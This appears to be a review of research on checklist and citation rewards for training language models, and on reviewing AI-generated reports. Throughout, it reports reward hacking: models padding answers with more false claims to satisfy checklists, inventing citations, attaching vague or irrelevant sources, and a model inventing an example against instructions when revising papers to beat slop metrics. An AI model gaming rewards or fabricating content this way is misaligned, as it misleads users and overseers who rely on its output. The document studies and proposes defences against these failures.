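A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer the plain question as if it had the checklist. In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it measures closeness to the checklist, so it can't be used to find what the checklist leaves out.

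### When the checklist leaves things out

A more accurate judge doesn't solve that problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklist, judges from the same three-model panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges without the checklist also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

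| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Items that required certain content to be present carried 90.2% of the checklists' weight, and the share of them that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Items about errors or things to avoid carried 8.6%, and the share satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Only 3.6% of the weight was on items that required the judge to check whether the content was correct. The model improved most on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

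The broad "presence-based" category includes items that name a particular fact, which carried about half of all the weight. An answer that gets the fact wrong shouldn't satisfy these items, but the checklists did little to discourage errors in whatever else the model added.

The model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more presence-based items tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of items satisfied (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they were longer, not because each claim was less reliable.

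That affects how to interpret the drop in factual correctness, because the judges' instructions based the rating on the number of errors. An answer with one or two minor errors scored 5, and one with five or more false claims scored 1. A longer answer with the same error rate would therefore score lower. Counting errors is reasonable for medical advice, where each false claim could do harm, but it partly explains why the judges preferred the shorter answers.

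The preference for the untrained model also varies with the field and the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports blind comparisons with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. In medicine, two judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. In science, one judge preferred it in 90% and the other in 1%. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. Their panel consists of language models, which may share errors with the training judges. When the team compared the judges with medical experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 out of 100 for agreement and the panel members scored 80 to 81. The difference is modest, so a panel rejection doesn't prove that the training judge was wrong. The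 evidence on the cause of the decline is correlational because the team did not train a model on a more balanced checklist.

### Items that ask for a mechanism

None of these studies reports separate results for items that ask for a mechanism, and the models wrote answers to questions, not research documents. Applying the findings to mechanism checks is therefore an inference.

Some of the training items do ask for mechanisms. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a checklist from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. The checklist is for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Four of its 16 items ask for the anatomical reason. One of these four requires a numbered list of at least three factors, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" in an explanation of why younger children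 are at risk. A model could learn to produce that list and phrase for similar questions without explaining the injury correctly.

Whether a model can raise its reward by naming required content without analysing it depends on how the checklist items are worded. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring the change in reward. In medicine, naming something from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. In science, where many items required a specific derivation, naming something had no detectable benefit. By analogy, "Mentions a mechanism" should be much easier to exploit than an item that spells out the steps.

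### Dropping items at random

If a rubric item always counts, a trick that satisfies it reliably earns reward. Rubric Dropout makes such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining items, so their rewards are still comparable.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on unfamiliar questions using a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives Sonnet's scores. The first two columns are averages from late in training (steps 400 to 600).

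| Test | Ordinary reward | Half the items dropped | Peak with the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 28.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| ResearchQA | 50.4% | 57.4% | 67.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, which tests answers to scholarly questions, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score ten points higher than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

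Ordinary dropout works less well when several items require the same thing. If each of the four items about the elbow's anatomy has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all four are left out together only one time in 16. *Block Dropout* keeps or drops similar items together, so all four are left out half the time. Across six comparisons, this method scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout.

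Most of these results come from single runs, so differences of a few points may be noise. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter medical model, which the team ran twice with ordinary dropout. Its average scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so ordinary dropout appeared to help by three points in one run and not at all in the other. The 2.8-point gain for Block Dropout comes from the later pair of runs on this model. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout was 1.1 points better.

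Dropout changes how often each item counts, not what it asks for. A false statement that no item covers still costs nothing.

### Rewarding accuracy as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested several ways to penalise unnecessary and false content. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model and medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues, but a different training judge. Their own method, FORK, splits an answer into sentences and measures precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It then combines precision P with the checklist score C:

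reward = 2PC / (P + C)

This formula gives a low reward if either precision or the checklist score is low, so a high checklist score can't fully make up for poor precision. In the road-salt example, answer A has a precision of 1 and a checklist score of 0.50, for a reward of 0.67. Answer B has a precision of 0.5 and a checklist score of 0.83, for a reward of 0.63, so including the false sentence no longer increases the reward. Replacing that sentence with a correct explanation would raise answer B's reward to 0.91.

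GPT-5.4 evaluated the trained models:

| Training reward | Checklist score | Precision | Characters per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary checklist | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Checklist plus items for accuracy and necessity | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
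| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Adding two general items to a checklist with dozens of others barely helped, as we would expect from the road-salt arithmetic. FORK doubled precision but slightly reduced coverage. Ryu and colleagues changed only the reward, so their results are better evidence that the reward causes the decline than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations are.

FORK still depends on an LLM judge to recognise false statements. The training judge's verdicts on factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models. The trained model's ratings for factual correctness were similar to the untrained model's, so FORK seems to have prevented the loss of accuracy without improving it.

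### Grouping items that belong together

When the reward is a weighted sum of checklist items, a model can make up for missing the most important point by satisfying several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a user who writes "My baby has a fever". A model trained on an ordinary checklist replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

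The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts checklist items into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if all its items are met, so a model can't earn points by meeting only the easy ones. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels the credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. For road salt, one group could require the temperature limit, the mechanism and a substitute for colder nights, and lose its credit if the answer gives a false mechanism.

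The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own checklist. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate items, with a shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
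| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers barely helped, but grouping the same items without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the benefit seems to come from no longer adding up separate items, not from the all-or-nothing rule. The trained models still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness under every reward in the table. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still increase the reward.

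The figures for the trained models are averages of three runs, which makes them more dependable than most results in this area. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and judged the answers, which could have favoured the method, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote the groups.

The benefit may not extend to research reports. On ResearchQA, ProRubric scored 61.1, lower than the ordinary sum at 62.9. The paper attributes the difference to the value of breadth in answers to scholarly questions.

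### Attacking the checklist before training

A developer can also look for gaps before training starts. Another team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, has language models attack and repair each checklist for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every item but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse.
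3. A repairer revises the checklist to catch it.
4. The program accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails an item and a reviewer approves the changes.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original checklist covered only the capital, so the answer got full marks. The revised checklist also covers the location.

The team tested the checklists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Checklists written in a single attempt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, and attack and repair raised this to 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. The number of items hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one set of tests), so the improvement came mainly from better items. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, which suggests that concrete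 bad answers were an important part of the method.

The repaired checklists also produced better models. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following test that adjusts for response length. The rate rose to 30.2% after training with single-attempt checklists and to 33.6% with repaired ones. The team did not measure exploitation during training, so this is only indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

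Attack and repair can fix only the defects that the models detect. If the judge wrongly treats rock salt as giving off heat when it dissolves, it won't confirm the false explanation as a defect, and the checklist will keep rewarding that explanation.

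## What happens when models are asked or rewarded for citations

Asking a language model for sources can lead it to invent more of them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured this effect in models without search tools and looked for signs that training had caused it. Naboulsi pre-registered the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

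### An experiment with four prompts

The experiment used 900 questions about US federal court cases, medicine and other academic research. A third had a well-known correct source, a third had an obscure one, and a third had none.

Twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training, answered every question. They belonged to three open-weight model families with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family had a *base* version, which has learned only to continue text, and three *post-trained* versions, which developers had trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The checkpoints received each question with four different prompts:

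| Prompt | Instruction added to the question |
|---|---|
| Question only | None |
| Request for citations | Give at least two academic citations in a standard format |
| Permission to be unsure | Admit uncertainty about whether a source exists instead of guessing |
| Length control | Write at least three substantial paragraphs |

A program looked up the citations in publication and court databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed the doubtful ones. An answer counted as containing a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fabricated, so an answer with no citations counted as clean.

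| Prompt | Base models: answers with a fabrication | Post-trained models: answers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

These figures are statistical estimates that weight each type of question equally. The raw share for post-trained models rose less, from 39.5% to 68.9%.

Base models had low fabrication rates because most of their answers contained no citations to fabricate. Only 5% to 21% of their answers included one, compared with 76% to 84% for the post-trained versions. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which cites heavily and whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt requested citations. The rise for post-trained models hardly changed with the extra checkpoints, so it is more dependable than the result for base models.

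Length explains only part of the rise in fabrications, although longer answers have room for more citations. In the length control, which asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of post-trained models' answers contained fabrications. That is 11 percentage points more than with the question alone, but 28 points fewer than with the request for citations.

Another part comes from the number of citations. Across all twelve checkpoints, the request raised the average from 0.87 to 1.48 citations per answer, and an answer counts as containing a fabrication if even one citation is fake. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being fake, going from one citation to two would raise the chance of a fabrication in the answer from 40% to 64%, even though each citation was just as reliable as before. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, Naboulsi compared how strongly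 the request affected post-trained and base models. The odds ratio was 6.75, where 1 would mean no difference, and it fell to 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations.

Giving models permission to be unsure cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. This is an easy way to reduce citations from memory, though it may also remove some real ones.

### Possible reward hacking, but no proof

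Developers often train models on judgments of which answer is better. If the judges don't check sources, a fabricated reference can earn as much credit as a real one, and training will encourage both. Naboulsi set out to test this explanation for fabricated references against a simpler one, that models fabricate them only because they can't remember the real ones.

Fabrication rose steeply with post-training. For obscure works, it went from 4.8% of answers in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. The rise was about as steep for well-known works, although Naboulsi had predicted that it would be steepest for obscure ones, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it.

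The failed prediction was initially weak evidence because Naboulsi had tested only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, which gave the study a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The timing of the rise also raises doubts about whether reward was the main cause. The odds of a fabrication were 10 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times the base model's after each of the two later stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward, so the models could have learned to cite from those examples.

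Naboulsi built a simple preference model to test whether a careless judge would favour the post-trained models. It used four surface features, which were the number of citations, their formatting, and the plausibility of the author names and of the publication venues. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. Given two answers to the same question, one from a base model and one from its post-trained version, it preferred the post-trained version's answer 86% of the time.

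The preference model favored the final version because it cited more. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. Plausible names and tidy formatting added almost nothing. The model learned from answers in the experiment, not from people's votes, so the result shows what a judge that counts citations would reward, but not that developers' judges behave this way.

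Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. The main rival explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, so a model that must supply two sources but can't look any up may invent them to comply. The length control doesn't rule this out. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model with different rewards.

The results may not extend to deep research agents, which can search, or to frontier models, which the study didn't include. The exact rates are also uncertain. In a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, about 80% of the citations that the judge called fabricated really were. The same check found that 8 of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed were actually fabricated, so Naboulsi had the judge re-examine thousands more. Without that correction, the rate for post-trained models rose from 31.7% to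 57.2%, a smaller increase but still a large one.

### Do people and LLM judges prefer more citations?

User votes provide more direct evidence of what training might reward. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes by users who compared answers from search-enabled language models. It classifies each citation by whether it supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to the claim it accompanies, then estimates how the number of each type relates to the votes. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29, where zero means no relationship), and also answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). The number of contradicting citations had no significant relationship with the votes.

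Users therefore rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. They would have had to open the page and read it closely to spot some of the irrelevant ones, because the source was loosely related to the claim or the claim differed only slightly from the source.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews. A large lead in citations almost decided the vote, even if the review barely discussed the works it cited. Reviews that interpreted a few important works often lost. Voters may have been rewarding broader coverage as well as the citations themselves.

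Researchers seem less swayed by the number of citations in an answer. In *SciArena* (2025), where they voted on answers to scientific questions, that number mattered much less than in *Search Arena*. They preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and had four language models judge the same pairs. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they defined as

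diversity = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different works give a diversity of 2. Eight citations, two to each of those works, also give 2, while four citations to a single work give 0.

The next table shows how a difference of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points. The estimates adjust for the answer's length and for how much of its content was missing from the other answer.

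| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

None of these judges significantly favoured a higher citation count. But once diversity is held constant, a higher count often means citing the same works again, so the negative numbers may reflect a dislike of repetition. Citing an additional work usually increases both count and diversity.

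The language models rewarded diversity more than the researchers did, even though only the researchers could open the sources. A model could exploit that preference by citing many different works, whether or not they support its claims. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four built as a judge for training, penalized a high citation count most. A developer can't assume that every judge rewards more citations, or that a judge chosen for training shares readers' preferences.

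### A reward that reads the sources

Developers can avoid relying on such preferences by rewarding citations only after checking them. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used this approach to train a deep research agent with 8 billion parameters. Most of the reward came from a checklist about the content of each answer, and a separate citation reward worked as follows:

1. A program splits the answer into claims and lists the identifiers that each claim cites. A valid identifier leads to a passage that the agent retrieved.
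2. The program calculates *V*, the share of distinct identifiers that are valid. If the answer cites nothing, *V* is 0.
3. An LLM judge gives each claim a support score *r*. For a claim with citations, the judge reads the cited passages together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. For a claim without citations, the score is 0 if the judge decides that it needs a source and 1 if it doesn't.
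4. The judge gives each claim a relevance score *p*, which is 1 if the cited passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without citations gets 1.
5. The program combines the two scores:

claim score = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × *V*

Shao and colleagues call *r* recall and *p* precision, but their precision is more lenient than the citation precision described earlier, because a passage only has to be relevant. Here is an invented answer with four claims:

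| Claim | Citation | *r* | *p* | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock salt stops working below about −21 °C | A, which fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt corrodes bridges and kills roadside trees | B, which supports only the corrosion | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Half of all road crews use too much salt | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The next section compares two salts | None, and it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

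The average claim score is 0.67 and both identifiers are valid, so the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

### Shortcuts that remain open

The scores below come from applying the formula to changed versions of that answer. They show what the reward permits, assuming the judge makes no mistakes, and are not results from training.

| Change to the answer | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 |
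| Cite an invented identifier for the claim about road crews | 0.67 |
| Cite A for the claim about road crews, although A doesn't mention them | 0.80 |
| Replace the claim about bridges and trees with "Salt can damage structures", citing B | 0.85 |
| Add six sentences that need no source | 0.92 |
| Delete the claim about road crews | 0.93 |

The term *V* penalizes invented identifiers. In Naboulsi's experiment, a model could satisfy the prompt with an invented reference, but here a program compares every identifier with the passages the agent retrieved. The question about whether an uncited claim needs a source prevents the agent from getting full marks by citing one safe claim and leaving its other factual claims without sources.

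However, the claim about road crews scores 0 whether its citation is irrelevant or missing, so the agent loses nothing by attaching a real but irrelevant source, and gains if the judge mistakenly accepts it. Adding an irrelevant source to a good one needn't lower the score either, because the judge reads a claim's sources together.

Vaguer claims are a more serious problem. "Salt can damage structures" is easier to support than a statement about both bridges and trees, but it is less useful. Deleting an unsupported claim is sometimes right, but deleting one that was true and important earns the same reward. Sentences that need no source raise the average without adding information. Copying a source word for word also guarantees support, and the formula doesn't measure whether the source is correct.

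An agent can also cite sources for claims that are easier to support and leave its main conclusion uncited. In an example published by Shao and colleagues, an agent answers a question about how a mutation in the gene CACNA1A causes disease. It concludes that the mutation probably makes nerve cells too excitable, but leaves this conclusion outside the citation tags. The tagged text that follows includes a statement that a database lists the mutation as harmful. A source could fully support that statement without providing any evidence for the mechanism.

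The judge could still decide that the conclusion needs its own source and penalise it, and the agent acknowledges that it found no direct measurements of this mutation's effects. One example also can't show whether the reward encouraged the habit. But a reader who sees several citations after a stated mechanism could easily assume they support it.

The content checklist limits some of these shortcuts, because an answer that omits or blurs a required fact can lose points on it. During training, a language model also compares the agent's answers and adds checklist items, some of which penalise bad habits. Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying as an example of a habit these items can suppress.

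A separate formatting reward in DR Tulu gives 30% of its points to any answer with at least one pair of citation tags, whatever the tags contain.

### A version that also counts citations

*DEEPRUBRIC* trains an agent of the same size with a similar citation reward. It keeps the 0.6 and 0.4 weights and the claim scores, but replaces *V* with

*vm*(0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*).

The four terms are:

- ***v*** is the share of identifiers that are valid.
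- ***m*** is the share of cited claims with at least 18 characters and four words or similar units.
- ***d*** measures how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the answer.
- ***n*** is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1.

The minimum length stops the agent from earning full marks by tagging single words. The spread term discourages it from putting all its citations in one paragraph, although a good answer may have most of its factual claims in one place. The source count makes it harder to score well with a single source, but it also rewards sources that the answer doesn't need. If an answer already cites two sources, attaching four more to the same claims can raise the citation reward by about 0.05, as long as the judge still finds the claims supported and the citations relevant.

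That gain adds only about 0.01 to the total reward, because citations have a weight of 20%. It could still matter when several answers to the same question are otherwise equally good.

The content checklist makes up 50% of the total reward's weight, and the claim scores make up 12%. Another 8% depends on the identifiers and on the citations' length, spread and number, and 4% on whether the answer has any citations. So half of the 24% for citations depends on features that a program can check without comparing a claim with its source.

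Even the claim scores can miss errors. The judge's instructions define a claim as fully supported if the source supports most of its information, so a long claim with one wrong number could get full marks. The content checklist also checks accuracy. When the researchers replaced three to five facts with false ones in each of 750 reports, the checklist scored the original higher than the altered version 94% of the time.

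### Did the citation rewards help?

Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without. The branches performed comparably, and Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that the checklist improved the agent. This is close to the experiment needed to settle Naboulsi's question, but because the agent could search and the reward checked its sources, it doesn't show what happens when a reward merely counts citations.

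In the main run, they switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving results and was slowing training. They switched it back on at step 3,350, after citation quality had dropped. The table shows scores on 100 questions about scientific literature. The first three rows come from *DEEPRUBRIC*, and the last row is the starting scores plus the gains that Shao and colleagues report.

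| Stage of DR Tulu's training | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Not yet used | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| Step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Step 1,900 | Still off | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Step 4,000 | On since step 3,350 | 90.5% | 71.6% |

Citation quality improved greatly while the reward was on or soon afterwards, then fell by about two points. When the reward was switched back on, precision recovered but recall did not. With only 100 questions, changes of two points could be due to chance. An agent may keep citing well for a while after the reward stops and then slowly get worse, which would fit both the branches and the main run.

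*DEEPRUBRIC* also reports better citations after training, with precision rising from 83.9% to 91.5% and recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. Its comparisons between versions of the method vary how the checklist is made but not the citation reward, so they can't separate the effects of the two. They also don't show whether the reward terms for the spread and number of citations made the citations more useful to readers.

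## How to combine cheap checks with checks of content

A reviewer can run cheap checks on a whole document and save the expensive ones for the claims that matter most. Suppose a county that uses rock salt on its roads receives a generated report with 200 claim–citation pairs. The report recommends buying calcium chloride for nights below −21 °C. The reviewer could check it in this order:

| Step | What the reviewer does | What a pass permits the reviewer to conclude |
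|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | Runs a program that looks for missing sections, empty fields and citations with no entry in the reference list | The report has the parts that the later checks need |
| 2. Existence | Looks up every reference in publication indexes and a database of retractions | The cited works are real, and the database lists no retractions |
| 3. Support | Compares a random sample of claim–citation pairs with their sources | The share of unsupported pairs in the report is probably within a certain range |
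| 4. Key claims | Checks every claim that the recommendation depends on against its source and independent evidence | The recommendation rests on claims that are probably true |
| 5. Mechanism | Derives a prediction from the explanation and tests it under new conditions | The explanation survived a test it could have failed |
| 6. Coverage | Tries to answer the county's questions using only the report | The report contains enough to answer those questions |

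The steps that take the least effort come first, and a serious failure at any step can end the review. Some steps also depend on earlier ones. For example, a reviewer has to confirm that a source exists before comparing a claim with it.

Checking 60 pairs at five minutes each takes five hours, but the recommendation may depend on only three claims. A reviewer with only one hour should skip step 3 and check those three claims. The random sample is more useful to an organisation that receives many reports from the same system and wants to know how reliable that system's citations are.

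### Rejecting reports and ranking them

A report without references is worth sending back for repair, because the reviewer has nothing to compare its claims with. But it may still be sound, as 14 of the 29 reports without references were in the invented example of 1,000 reports.

Ranking reports by a structural feature is harder to justify than rejecting them by one. A reference count can identify reports with too few references to check. Ranking by that count assumes that reports with more references are better across the whole range, but a report with 80 references isn't necessarily better than one with 40. Likewise, Yu and Wang's linter can reject a broken record, but it missed every wrong number, so it can't show which of two valid records is more accurate.

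Ranking reports by their number of references also gives writers a reason to pad, because every extra reference helps. If the county instead sets a minimum of ten, writers gain nothing by adding an eleventh.

### Richer structural measures

More elaborate measures might rank documents better. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces six for research papers. It defines *scientific slop* as recurring breakdowns in how the reasoning connects across a paper whose parts each look plausible on their own.

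| Measure | What raises the slop score |
|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Sections, figures, tables and other labelled items that no other section refers to |
| Repetition | Sentences that copy at least half their text from an earlier section |
| Argument order | Key claims in the introduction that come before their strongest supporting sentence |
| Citation isolation | Citing sentences that don't connect the cited work to any other work |
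| Figure content | Material in a diagram of the method that doesn't show the method, such as experimental settings |
| Missing examples | A table of results, but no concrete input, output or case anywhere in the paper |

The team paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones, matching them by topic and type of paper where possible. The combined score was higher for the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Binoculars, a detector based on word probabilities, identified the AI paper in 68.7% of pairs, and cross-section references alone did so in 90.5%. With a cutoff that flagged 5% of human papers, cross-section references flagged 65% of AI papers, 13 times the rate.

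Differences in how the team processed the papers may have inflated these figures. It read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct the structure of 229 AI papers from PDFs. If the reconstruction lost some cross-references, those papers would look more disconnected than they are. All the human papers had also been accepted at leading venues, while most of the AI papers came from a conference that accepted 48 of 247. The measures may therefore have detected weaker papers as well as AI authorship.

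There is some evidence that slop scores track quality. Oh and colleagues scored submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for slop and found that papers with higher scores tended to get lower ratings from reviewers, including for soundness. Rejected papers also tended to have higher slop scores than accepted ones in every year from 2017 to 2025.

But a soundness rating is a reviewer's opinion, and the study did not test the scores against factual correctness. A paper could refer in every section to a table of wrong results and still get a perfect score for cross-references.

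These measures are also easy to game. The team gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of each AI paper's flagged passages, with instructions for fixing them, and had it revise the paper three times. The average share of items without a cross-section reference started 20 percentage points above the human average and ended 66 points below it. In one conclusion, the model added references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no claim. Another paper had no concrete example, so the model invented one about a falling rubber ball, despite an instruction not to invent one.

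The results improved when a second model compared every change with the original paper, the code and the experiment records, and reversed the unsupported ones. After three rounds, the papers were closer to the human average on all six measures than with any other method the team tried. When the records contained no example, the revised paper included a statement that there was none. Revisions broke a safeguard, such as the rule against losing reported numbers, in 23% of rounds without the second model and in none with the complete method. A structural measure can therefore help a reviewer find passages to examine, but the reviewer needs evidence about the content to decide whether a repair is right.

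### Sampling claim–citation pairs

For step 3, suppose the county's reviewer picks 60 of the 200 pairs at random and finds that 9 are unsupported. The estimated rate is *p* = 9/60, or 15%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The calculation is

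(0.182 ± 0.096) / 1.064,

which gives about 8% to 26%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

In a report with 200 pairs, that range means 16 to 52 unsupported pairs. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because the formula assumes a very large report and the reviewer has already checked 30% of this one. Still, the reviewer can't tell from the sample whether the report is fairly careful or a quarter of its citations fail. Even if all 60 pairs had passed, the interval would be zero to 6%, or up to 12 unsupported pairs.

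Halving the width of the interval requires checking four times as many pairs. With 240 pairs from a longer report and the same 15% failure rate, the interval would be about 11% to 20%.

The interval also assumes that every verdict is correct. Suppose the reviewer uses an LLM judge that catches 80% of unsupported pairs but also flags 10% of supported ones. If the judge flags 15% of the sample, the best estimate of the true rate is

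(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 7%,

less than half the apparent rate. To make this correction, the reviewer needs to know the judge's error rates on similar claims, which means having people check some of the same pairs.

A random sample can also miss the one claim that matters. The county's recommendation depends on three claims:

- Rock salt can't melt ice below −21 °C.
- Calcium chloride can.
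- The county has 30 nights a year that cold.

The first two are true. The source for the third is a weather station on a mountain pass, but nearly all the county's roads are in the valley, where such nights are rare. That error undermines the case for buying calcium chloride.

Each pair has a 30% chance (60/200) of being in the sample, so the reviewer has a 70% chance of missing the one for the weather claim. If each key claim has one citation, the chance that the sample includes all three is less than 3%. Even if the sample includes the weather claim, it adds only one failure to the count, the same as a wrong citation in the report's history of road salt. A key claim without a citation can't be in the sample. The reviewer therefore has to identify the key claims and check all of them.

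### Tracing what the conclusion depends on

One way to find the key claims is to list what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. Qian and Ge propose recording this information in a *verification graph*, a network that links a document's claims to evidence and to each other. The links show whether evidence supports, contradicts, qualifies or replaces a claim, and which claims depend on others. The graph also records how the AI system produced the document and the resources needed to check it.

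Their example of a false score gain shows how a reviewer would use the graph:

| Claim | Depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The new method scored 58.1 | – | Score in the log: 0.581. Test data: "test" |
| The baseline scored 52.3 | – | Score in the log: 0.523. Test data: "test_v1" |
| The new method gained 5.8 points | Both claims above | The two scores and the two test-data records |

Suppose the reviewer can either open five pieces of evidence or rerun the experiment once. Rerunning it would not reveal the error, but the graph shows that the gain depends on a comparison. Two pieces of evidence confirm the scores, and two more show that the scores came from different versions of the test data, so the reviewer finds the error after opening four pieces.

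A similar graph of the county's report would link the recommendation to the weather claim and the weather claim to the station's record, but the reviewer would still have to notice that the station is on a mountain.

Qian and Ge divide the cost of verification into three parts:

- **Representation cost** is the effort of making a document checkable, for example by extracting its claims and linking them to evidence.
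- **Checking cost** is what the checks themselves use, such as a reviewer's time or computing power.
- **Trust cost** is the effort of finding out how reliable the checks are and what they miss, for example by testing an LLM judge on cases with known answers.

They recommend a separate budget for each, because the resources used may not be measured in the same unit. The three seconds for the check and the 40 minutes for the rerun in their example include only the time spent checking. Someone also has to build the graph and make sure that its records are accurate, which could take much longer than three seconds.

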